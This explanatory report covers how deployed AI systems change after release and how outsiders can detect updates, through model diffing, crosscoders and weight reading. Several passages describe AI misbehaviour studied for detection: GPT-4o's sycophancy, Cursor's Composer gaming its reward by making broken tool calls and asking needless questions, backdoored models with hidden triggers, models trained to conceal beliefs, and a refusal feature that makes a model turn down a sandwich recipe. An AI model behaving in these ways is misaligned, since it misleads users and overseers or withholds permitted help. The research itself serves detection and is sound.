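# Independent evaluation of continually updating AI systems and the limits set by closed models

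## How AI systems change after release

AI systems that companies run as online services often change after release. A company can replace the model behind a product name, rewrite the model's instructions, or add filters. Some systems also keep notes about their users or adjust how they work as people use them. Developers and outside evaluators, such as academics and government institutes, evaluate these systems by measuring what they can do and how they tend to behave. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, so outsiders see only what the owner's service shows them, which may not include notice of a change.

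On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described uncritical praise for virtually any idea, including support for delusions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

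OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update before launch. Automated test sets covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests could block a launch, but they covered mostly harm done by malicious users. A small number of ordinary users received the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and they seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some of the experienced staff who talked to the model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good test results, launched the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

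The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it partly measured success by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the training signals. OpenAI thinks that adding these ratings, one of the update's changes, helped make the model more inclined to agree with people. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

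### From training to service

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure that uses them to predict the next piece of text. Training sets the weights. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, and most chatbot updates involve some form of it. For GPT-4o, OpenAI trained a base model on examples of ideal answers and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI released five major updates of this sort in GPT-4o's first year, all under the same name.

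A snapshot is a fixed version of a model. Programs use a model through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns the model's output, and each request must name a model. The name may refer to a single snapshot, or it may be an alias, which the provider can point to a new snapshot at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose API has offered the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while the model behind it has changed several times. Anthropic and Google document aliases that work the same way. A researcher who sends the same questions to an alias in March and September may therefore have tested two different models.

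What outsiders can learn about a model depends on their access to it. Black-box access gives them only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals or the ability to fine-tune, and white-box access adds the full internals, including the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the public has white-box access to it. For a closed model, the public usually has black-box access and perhaps a little more.

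Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), points out that the freezing is easy to overlook, although the later steps depend on it. The model does not learn while people outside the company are using it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. The praise can still affect the next version if the company collects it and trains on it, as happened with thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o.

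### Changes to the model and changes around it

OpenAI repaired its chatbot in two steps in April 2025. On Sunday night it introduced a new system prompt without changing the model's weights, and on Monday it replaced the weights by rolling back to an earlier version. Users saw the chatbot's behaviour change both times.

Abraham and Bucknall classify changes by whether they affect the model or the system around it. Changes to the model include new weights from further training, distillation (training one model to imitate another, usually larger one) and quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model costs less to run). Changes to the system are more varied. They can affect the system prompt, the classifiers that screen requests and answers, the sources the system retrieves documents from, the tools it can use, the amount of computation it may use for an answer,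 and the routing that decides which model handles a request. Abraham and Bucknall add a surface layer for cases where the chatbot and the API behave differently under one name, or where the provider swaps models in the middle of a session.

A product name can mislead testers when the service routes some requests to other models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it sent cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and sent flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Last Week in AI's *5 new models, 9 misalignment incidents, some Dots* (2026). Someone who tests the hacking skill of "Opus 5.5" through the ordinary service is therefore measuring an older model whenever Anthropic reroutes a request. The resulting score fairly describes what a customer gets, but it is little evidence about the weights of Opus 5.5. The score could also jump if Anthropic changed the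 routing rule, even if both models stayed the same.

Most current AI rules apply to the model, as Abraham and Bucknall observe, but many changes after release are made to the system around it. Providers can change either without telling anyone.

### Four levels of learning

In all the cases so far, someone at the company decided to change something, but other systems change through use. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, sorts systems by what carries past experience forward.

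| Level | What carries experience forward | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Each query stands alone |
| In-context | The conversation so far | Until the session ends |
| Storage-based | Notes, files or a database that the system writes and later reads | Across sessions |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or the way the system's parts connect | Across sessions |

In their notation, a system's state, z, is everything it has kept at a given moment, which may include earlier messages, stored memories and the weights themselves. The system answers an input x by drawing from a probability distribution over possible outputs, p(output | z, x). After each exchange, an update rule computes a new z from the input, the output and any feedback. In a frozen system z never changes, so the distribution depends only on x, but in any other system the same input can have a different distribution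 later.

Even a system that has not been updated can give different answers to the same question, because it samples each answer from a probability distribution. A different answer is therefore weak evidence that the system has changed. To detect a change, an evaluator has to ask the question many times at each date and compare the spread of the answers.

Whose experience goes into z also matters. Stored memory and weight learning can run separately for each user. Two customers who start with the same snapshot then gradually come to use different systems, and an evaluator who opens a new account tests a third system with an empty memory. The provider can also pool experience into a single model, so that one group's habits change what everyone else receives. The levels can be combined. For example, a chatbot with memory learns both within a conversation and across conversations.

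Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude ordinary version releases and user-initiated fine-tuning from continual learning, because neither is a continuous and automatic response to experience. The GPT-4o update therefore does not count, though it affected users as much as anything on the list. Barez reserves the term for changes to weights, leaving out memory and document retrieval, because an operator can delete a harmful document from a store but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That is a good reason to worry more about weights. The wider definition is more useful for judging only whether a test result still holds, since a system with a full memory may behave differently from the one tested even if its weights have not changed.

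### How far each level has reached the market

Every mainstream chatbot learns within a conversation, and many systems also use stored information. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe learning from context and memory as already in wide use, and they list chatbots' memory features, the reusable "skills" that agents load from files, and systems that look up documents before answering. Fully frozen systems, which by their definition carry nothing over even between turns, are now mostly limited to programmers sending single, unconnected requests to an API.

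It is harder to say whether weight learning is already in use. Pacchiardi and colleagues call it a matter of research. In January 2026 Barez wrote that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models (the most capable ones) and judged it to be still fairly distant. In August 2026 the investor Tunguz (2026) told readers that every model they had ever used stopped changing the day its training ended. This still seems right for general chatbots, but it was already wrong for users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

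Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company retrained it on which suggestions users accepted and rejected. In the paper's simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

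The method encourages frequent releases because the calculation that improves the model is valid only for data that the current version produced. Each time the weights change, Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect a new set of accepted and rejected suggestions. One round took between one and a half and two hours.

Cursor has applied the same approach beyond Tab, its autocomplete tool. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes its use on Composer, a model that writes and edits code on request, running commands as it goes. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (pieces of text) from live use, turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights and runs the result through its own test suites. If nothing has got significantly worse, it deploys the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. In an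 A/B test on Composer 1.5, edits by the improved model survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

The gains are modest, and the faults are at least as informative. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a garbled command to read a file. Composer was therefore never penalized for broken calls, and it learned to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made. It could avoid being scored on a risky edit by asking a clarifying question, so training pushed it to ask questions instead. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not intervened. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. GPT-4o had gone wrong in a similar way, because a signal taken from users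 rewarded something close to, but not the same as, what OpenAI wanted.

Whether this counts as weight learning at the frontier depends on how strictly one defines "learning" and "frontier". Composer's weights change after deployment in response to the pooled experience of all its users. But Cursor still freezes and tests each new version before anyone uses it, so the process also resembles the old release cycle run very fast. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the later Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's coding benchmark, against 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. These scores are close, but they cover only coding, on a test that Cursor designed. The published results of the five-hour cycle are for the older Composer 1.5.

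Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had since acquired Cursor and trained its new general model, Grok 4.5, alongside it. One company now has both live training and a leading general-purpose model, but this is not evidence that Grok's weights change with use. The safest reading for late 2026 is that updating model weights based on live users' activity is an established commercial practice in at least one coding product, and that Barez's description still fits the big chatbots.

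### The tested object and the used object

As Barez describes safety testing by government institutes, an institute receives a model, tests it and writes a report, and then the developer deploys the model. The report is useful to the public because the deployed model is the one that was tested. Barez points out that if the model keeps learning after deployment, the report describes a version that nobody can use any more. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing a system along the path it takes as it learns, rather than at a single point.

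At the fastest update rate Cursor reports, a two-week outside evaluation would span about 67 versions of Composer. Cursor can run its automated suites on each one, but an outside team that needs days of expert probing could not test them all and would have to argue that its findings on one version apply to the next.

Testing the same model that is deployed does not guarantee a good test. OpenAI tested the version of GPT-4o that it later released, but missed the problem because it was not measuring it. Outsiders had less information, because OpenAI described its safety testing in public system cards for major launches, and it considered this one minor.

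## What weight access reveals about an update

With the weights of both versions of GPT-4o, an outsider in April 2025 could have compared the two models directly instead of waiting for OpenAI to explain the update. Researchers call this model diffing, and it resembles the way programmers review a new version of a program by reading only the lines that changed. The evaluator does not have to decide beforehand which behaviour to test. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that model diffing might have flagged GPT-4o's flattery before the public received the update.

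Outsiders cannot check that suggestion, because OpenAI does not release GPT-4o's weights. They have tried the technique on open-weight models, where it works very well on updates that teach a model one narrow thing. The evidence is much weaker for broad updates.

### Subtracting, comparing and intervening

If two versions have the same architecture, every weight in the new version has a counterpart in the old one, and an evaluator can subtract one from the other. If every difference is zero, the model has not changed. Any other result is hard to interpret, because training spreads even a small correction over nearly all the weights. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) studied tiny networks that had each learned one rule wrongly. Editing about three weights was typically enough to fix them. Ordinary fine-tuning also fixed them but changed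 432 or 433 of their 433 weights. In a model with billions of weights, subtraction gives billions of small differences without showing how they affect the model's behavior.

Activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes layer by layer as it processes an input, are easier to interpret than weights because researchers have tools for translating them into words. The evaluator gives both versions of the model the same text, records the activations at the same layer and token, and subtracts: δ = h(new) − h(old). Each h is a long list of numbers, so δ is the direction in which the update moved the model's internal state on that text.

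A difference in activations might have no effect on behaviour, so the evaluator also intervenes, using a technique called steering. They add or subtract a multiple of δ from the activations while the new version is answering, and see whether the suspect behaviour grows or fades. Steering needs controls, because any large disturbance can change a model's answers. *The Illusion of Expertise*, a 2026 study of vision-language models, compares removing a specialist domain's own difference with removing either a random direction or other domains' average difference at the same strength. Even with these controls, steering can affect several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Successful steering is evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but it does not explain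 the mechanism.

### The Activation Difference Lens

The best-known method of this kind comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran both versions of the model on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens. They then averaged the differences between the versions over all the texts, separately for each token position. Averaging largely cancels the effects of individual texts, leaving a constant shift that the fine-tuning adds to the activations on every input.

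They translated this average into words in two ways. The logit lens treats the average as if it had come from the model's last layer and reads off the tokens it would make most likely. This requires the middle layer to represent information in the same way as the last one, an assumption that *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tries to avoid by decoding the difference from its effect on later layers. Patchscope gives the model a prompt in which it copies one token after another, inserts a scaled version of the average where the next token should be, and records what the model outputs as the copy. Patchscope gave the better results in the original experiments.

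Finally, Minder and colleagues added the average back to the fine-tuned model while it answered 20 ordinary requests, using the largest multiple at which the answers still made sense. One of their models was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that other researchers had trained on sequences of numbers in a way that gave it a preference for cats. Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began offering a cosy cat coffee. Access to the weights therefore exposed a preference that a person reading the training data would have missed, because they would have seen only numbers.

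The full set contained 33 test models, built on 7 base models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six played a game in which they had to hide a secret word, and the last was the cat-loving model. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the training.

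Minder and colleagues tested whether these clues were useful in practice by giving them to an investigating agent based on GPT-5. The agent had to work out what each model had been trained for, and it could query both versions a limited number of times. A second language model, given the correct answer, graded the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Broad aim found (grade 2 or more) | Most details found (grade 4 or more) |
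|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with activation differences therefore did more than twice as well on the broad aim and, by the paper's count, over 30 times better on details. The second ratio is so high largely because the baseline score was tiny, and the agent still missed most of the details for about 70% of the models. A grade of 2 can mean only that the agent named the right topic. Still, it is striking that the agent found the topic in 82% of cases without asking the model any questions, while asking both versions fifty questions was far less successful.

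Minder and colleagues also tested the effect of the constant push. At each token, they replaced the part of the new model's activation that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the old model, and left the rest unchanged. If P is the projection onto that direction, the altered activation is P·h(old) + (1 − P)·h(new). This made the new model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents. On ordinary text, two of the three models improved, and the result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear.

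One simple explanation is that if every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by shifting its predictions towards cakes on every input. This bias is a form of overfitting, and it is easy to detect because it is always present. An update without a common theme may therefore leave much less to detect.

### Crosscoders

An average also reduces everything to one direction per position, although an update may have changed several things. Crosscoders try to separate them.

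Crosscoders build on sparse autoencoders. A model can represent more concepts than there are numbers in one of its activations, so it stores them as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of these directions, called features, and reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few of them. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary from two models at once. For each text, it selects a few active features and uses them to reconstruct both the old and the new model's activations, with a separate version of each feature for each model.

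The lengths of a feature's two versions indicate whether it belongs to the old model, the new model, or both. Researchers compute the ratio r = length(new) / (length(old) + length(new)). A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally. A value near 1 suggests that only the new model has it, and a value near 0 suggests that only the old model does.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss narrow changes because training rewards accurate reconstruction over all texts and only a limited number of features can be active at a time. A feature for one new habit is rarely active and improves overall reconstruction very little, so training favors features that both models use constantly, even if that habit is the whole point of the update.

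The method can also find differences that are not there. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment on the penalty that keeps the number of active features small. The crosscoder tended to produce features exclusive to one model when researchers added up the two lengths separately in that penalty, but produced none when they calculated the lengths jointly. Fine-tuning can also cause false alarms by rotating the direction of an existing feature. Barez and colleagues point out that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one, and advise treating every apparently exclusive feature as a hypothesis.

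In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) redesigned the training for narrow changes. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that the models do not share, and add to the training error the squared distance between the true activation difference and the difference those reserved features predict. Shared features cannot reduce this added term. They also have each version answer 100,000 prompts and then run both models on all the answers, so the comparison includes the changed behaviour even if the evaluator doesn't know what it is.

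Delta-Crosscoder found features that controlled the new behaviour in all ten narrow test models, which were of the same kinds as before. A crosscoder that sets aside some features as shared did so in six, and an ordinary crosscoder with 400 active features did so in four. Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to check whether the method would find false differences. It found none, since every value of r stayed between 0.492 and 0.506.

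Two features stood out in the models whose training included harmful advice. Adjusting the first raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers in both the old and new versions, so the fine-tuning had apparently activated something already there. The second controlled refusals. Turning it up made the models refuse harmless requests, and turning it down made them comply with dangerous ones. This feature would be useful to monitor in a system that trains on its own experience, where refusals may weaken. By default, Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data when training the crosscoder. Outsiders would rarely have that data, but leaving it out did not materially change the results.

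A simpler alternative is to learn a dictionary from the activation differences alone. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a model with 360 million weights to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when the prompt gave 2023. Kumar then scored each method from 0 to 1 on how cleanly its best feature separated the two cases. The difference dictionary scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

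The score of 0.40 was the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of the 2,500 test inputs, or 125 inputs, but 500 inputs contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could have caught only a quarter of them. However, Kumar chose the best feature using labels that showed which inputs contained the trigger, and a real evaluator would not know what to look for.

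All these methods assume that the two versions are closely related. But a company may replace a model with one of a different design, whose activations have a different length and cannot be subtracted directly from the old model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken address this with a crosscoder that assigns some features to model A only, some to model B only and the rest to both. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering each feature changed its own model's answers across 30 prompts and had almost no effect on the other model.

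A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, revealed a feature in GPT-OSS for refusing requests on copyright grounds. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features, but not this one. When they amplified it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

These examples came from a large set of features that the crosscoder marked as exclusive, most of which did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American one in four. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screen, followed by other tests. They also report early difficulties in applying it to a model and its fine-tuned version, so it is better suited to comparing a model with its replacement than to examining an ordinary update.

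### The objection from broad training

The successes above come mostly from models trained on one subject. Minder and colleagues raised this as the main objection to their own method and tested it by keeping 40,000 fine-tuning documents and mixing in growing amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten on the subject already weakened the readable trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. They also examined chat training, the broad stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and found minimal traces or none. Models adapted to a whole professional field fell between the chat-trained and single-subject models.

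A commercial update usually has many aims and draws on many kinds of data. It doesn't bias the model towards a single subject, so averaging over unrelated texts may reveal nothing about the update. If that is right, the 91% success rate reflects how the test models were made as much as how good the method is, and it cannot be applied to an update like GPT-4o's, which combined several changes.

The same experiments provide a partial reply. The agent could still identify false facts when it compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original text predictor, even though that difference also included all of the chat training. Evidently, the effects of a narrow final stage of training can still be identified after a broad one. But Minder and colleagues saw this as further evidence that narrow training leaves unrealistically strong traces, which seems the better interpretation.

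*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) can recover some of the lost information by comparing logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token, instead of activations. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 general texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores the fine-tuning raised most, then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. This can detect a word that the update has made slightly more likely everywhere, even if it is still far too unlikely for the model to write. The method beat the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, including two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data.

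The researchers also tried Diff Mining on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that another team had trained to hold 52 odd beliefs about what AI graders prefer, and then to conceal them. The resulting list contained words related to at least a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate" for the belief that graders like chocolate in recipes. The words are hints at best, since nobody would guess from "tech" alone that the model believed graders reward advice to keep up with technology. These beliefs also tend to involve a specific subject, whereas flattery can turn up in a conversation about anything. Diff Mining can work without the weights if it has the full set of scores from both versions.

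The most careful test of realism so far runs counter to Diff Mining's good results. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. It used seven training methods to make 61 models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. This meant that differences in readability could not simply reflect stronger behaviour.

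One of the seven methods imitates how a quirk might arise in a real update. The developers of OLMo, an open-weight model, publish its training data and procedure, so Szablewski and colleagues could alter part of that data and rerun a stage of the original training. They also used distillation to make another 96 models, called students. One of their tools was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It helped identify the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on the directly trained models and 16.3% on the students. The figure was 10.8% for the quirks built into OLMo's own training stage.

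The behaviour was just as visible to users in these harder cases, but it was harder to read from the model's internals. Szablewski and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that special fine-tuning documents have an unnatural style that leaves its own trace in the model, while a student learns from answers in the teacher's normal style. Since companies often use distillation to make cheaper models, the students may be closer to commercial practice than the usual test models.

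Their results on mixing in unrelated data partly contradict the earlier ones. With equal amounts of quirk data and unrelated data, the oracle's accuracy fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and barely moved in four. But mixing did tend to reduce readability for the logit lens, which is closer to what Minder and colleagues used, and the steering results were too sparse to support a conclusion. Holding the behaviour constant may also explain some of the difference, because in the earlier experiments mixing had sometimes weakened the model's grasp of the false facts. Diluting the data does not reliably hide a change, but building the change into normal training often makes it hard to find.

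Szablewski and colleagues worked with models of about a billion weights and altered only one training stage, so the percentages should not be applied to large commercial systems. They found that the tools generally worked better with an earlier version of the model for comparison. This is mildly encouraging for the study of updates, because the model before the update can serve as that earlier version.

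Part of the difference between an old version of a model and a new one can also come from chance. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), two fine-tuning runs that differed only in random seed ended up more than half as far from each other as from the original model. Someone who compares one old version with one new one cannot tell how much of the difference a second run would reproduce. The developer could repeat the training to find out, but an outsider normally has only the released run.

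Developers apply these methods to real products. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic used model diffing for the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, to track how signs that the model recognised tests emerged during training. It is unclear how much outsiders would learn from a model's internals beyond what a good comparison of answers shows. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model read pairs of responses from two models and summarised the differences. This approach matched a dictionary-based method on many measures and described behaviour more abstractly. The case for weight access is strongest when a behaviour rarely appears in answers, as with a hidden trigger.

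### Checkpoints from inside a training run

A few developers release the finished model along with many intermediate checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. Pythia, a family of models trained on a public collection of text, is the standard example, and OLMo is another. An evaluator can compare the checkpoints to see when during training a change happened.

According to Barez and colleagues, such studies broadly agree that features for individual tokens and surface patterns form before more abstract ones, and that a feature's direction keeps drifting for a while after its meaning has settled. The parts of a model that carry out a task can also change while its performance on that task stays the same. An explanation of how one version works may therefore be wrong for the next, even if both give the same answers.

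The drift also affects the evaluator's tools, since a dictionary learned at one checkpoint works less well at another. Delta-Crosscoder needed about 200 million tokens of text to train. Anyone following a model that changes every few hours, as Cursor's Composer has, would have to keep retraining such tools or at least rechecking them.

Checkpoints also let researchers restart training twice from the same point, change a single factor such as the order of the data, and compare the results. Unlike a before-and-after comparison, this can establish what caused a change. Changing the data itself gives the strongest evidence but is expensive. In one of the few large examples that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained three models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on differently filtered text and showed that filtering could remove knowledge related to biological hazards. Pythia and OLMo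 make such experiments feasible because their data is public as well as their checkpoints. However, those checkpoints mainly document how models form during pretraining and do not record commercial updates.

### Reading the weights directly

In November 2026 Nusrat and Nusrat tried a more direct method, showing a network's weights to a language model and asking what was wrong with the network. Their networks decide whether a request for head-and-neck radiotherapy can go to automated planning or needs a physicist's attention. Four written rules determine the right answer. Nusrat and Nusrat had planted a flaw in eighteen of the networks through the training data. Some of these networks ignored a rule, some applied an outdated threshold for the dose to the spinal cord, and some had a hidden trigger that sent certain faulty requests straight to automated planning.

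Claude Opus 5.5 received the rules and the network's weights, printed to four decimal places, but could not run code or test the network. It named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 cases, including all 15 without a hidden trigger. It then repaired all 16, changing a median of three weights. Fourteen of the repairs introduced no new errors on about 420,000 test requests.

It did much worse at recognising that nothing was wrong. It cleared two of the five healthy networks without pressure. It cleared a third only when told to give a final answer, and called that answer tentative. It raised a false alarm about the fourth, and its needless repair broke 2,018 correct decisions. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. Nusrat and Nusrat regard the performance on healthy networks as the most important result for clinical use, since a hospital needs an auditor that can approve a sound system. It also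 found only one of the three hidden triggers.

Ordinary testing was faster as well. Because the rules can be written as a program, a computer could check all 21 networks in the main experiment in 0.4 seconds, and it separated every flawed network from every healthy one. Opus 5.5 found the ignored rules and the shifted threshold in two to three minutes with up to 150 test requests and no access to the weights. Simple statistics on the weights found the same flaws, although Nusrat and Nusrat chose those statistics knowing which kinds of flaw they had planted. Reading the weights added a small repair that a physicist could inspect, with an account of where the fault lay.

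The largest of these networks had 4,801 weights. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) set 42 tasks on networks ranging from 2,000 weights to language models with 7 billion. The leading agents could read small networks and write working ones, but they could not patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 overall. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Takehi and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tried to identify which of two copies of a language model had learned sycophancy, the same fault as in GPT-4o. It could not tell from the weights, even though the model had only 270 million of them. It succeeded once it could inspect attention patterns, which are recorded while the model runs and show how strongly each token draws on the others.

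More capable readers may overcome some of these failures, but probably not all. Nusrat and Nusrat cite theoretical work showing how to build hidden triggers that no efficient inspection of the weights can reveal. Their auditor, Opus 5.5, could itself change during the study because they reached it through an alias instead of a dated snapshot. They state that their results describe the auditor as Anthropic served it on 2 November 2026.

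### What the weights leave out

An evaluator who has the weights from before and after an update still does not have the training data. Steering can produce text that resembles the data and may reveal its subject, but this reconstruction may be incomplete. It cannot show whose conversations a company used or which examples it removed.

Evaluators also can't tell from the weights why a change happened. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether the features they found came from deliberate training or from accidents in the data. In the GPT-4o case, a successful comparison might have found a new direction for praise, but it would not have shown that OpenAI had started to reward thumbs-up ratings, which someone would need to know to prevent the same mistake in the next update.

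The weights also don't include the system around the model. OpenAI's first repair of GPT-4o was a new system prompt, so comparing the weights from before and after it would have shown no change. The same is true of a new filter, a different routing rule or a growing store of memories. A model's behavior can also depend on the numerical precision used to run it. Some of the repairs that Opus 5.5 wrote for the radiotherapy networks used very large weights. They worked in the original tests, but in the 16-bit format that operators often use to save time, several of the repaired networks sent every request to automated planning, including all those that needed a physicist.

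## Measuring whether a system learns and what it forgets

If a system learns from use, it should do better on its tenth task because of the nine before it. Most benchmarks cannot detect this because the tester wipes the system's memory after each question and reports the overall share of right answers. That share would be the same whatever order the questions came in, so it can't show whether the system improved from early questions to later ones. In *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026), Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, compares the procedure to restarting your life every time you do something.

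Leaving the memory on and asking an existing benchmark's questions in a row does not show whether a system learns. Asawa explains why in a talk that Snorkel AI published as *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), using the example of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Solving one AIME problem barely helps with the next, so a flat score over the sequence could mean either that the system cannot learn or that there was nothing to learn. If the score rises, the later problems may just be easier.

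Asawa therefore wants tasks that share some structure a system can discover and reuse. The system also needs feedback, such as error messages or scores, and room to improve in ways that a stronger model would not achieve through greater capability alone.

Existing questions can still be useful if someone first checks how each affects performance on the others. For *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 120 coding tasks and 120 tool-use tasks from public benchmarks. Within each set, they gave a model one task as a worked example and measured whether the model's score on another rose or fell, for more than 14,000 ordered pairs. They kept a pair only if at least two of three models agreed on the direction. From these pairs they built sequences in which the earlier tasks mostly help or mostly interfere with a chosen later one.

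### The accuracy table

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, set out the usual way to record such results. A system learns T tasks in order, and after each one the tester measures it on all T tasks. R(i,j) is the score on task j after learning task i. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

| | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Score on task 3 |
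|---|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| After task 1 | 80 | 50 | 52 |
| After task 2 | 64 | 75 | 56 |
| After task 3 | 60 | 72 | 70 |

Average final accuracy is the mean of the last row, (60 + 72 + 70) / 3 = 67.3. Backward transfer measures how later learning changed accuracy on earlier tasks. It is the mean of R(T,j) − R(j,j) over every task except the last, because no task followed that one. The system scored 80 on task 1 right after learning it and 60 at the end, and it went from 75 to 72 on task 2, so backward transfer is (−20 − 3) / 2 = −11.5 points. The table also shows that the system lost 16 of the 20 points on task 1 while learning task 2.

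Forward transfer measures whether learning earlier tasks helps with a task the system has not reached yet. It is the mean of R(j−1,j) − R(0,j) from task 2 onwards, where row 0 is the system before any learning. In the example it is (5 + 6) / 2 = 5.5. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) notes that studies of language models routinely find that forward transfer is absent or negative. It also points out that a system with plenty of examples of a new task may master it from those alone, so earlier learning cannot improve the result.

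Neither average final accuracy nor backward transfer is enough alone. A system that never changes has a backward transfer of zero, the same score as one that learns new tasks without any effect on old ones. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares two ways of training BERT, a small language model, on a series of tasks. Retraining all the weights caused 19.9% forgetting, while freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones caused 0.6%. Full retraining still had the higher final average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, because it had learned enough to outweigh what it forgot.

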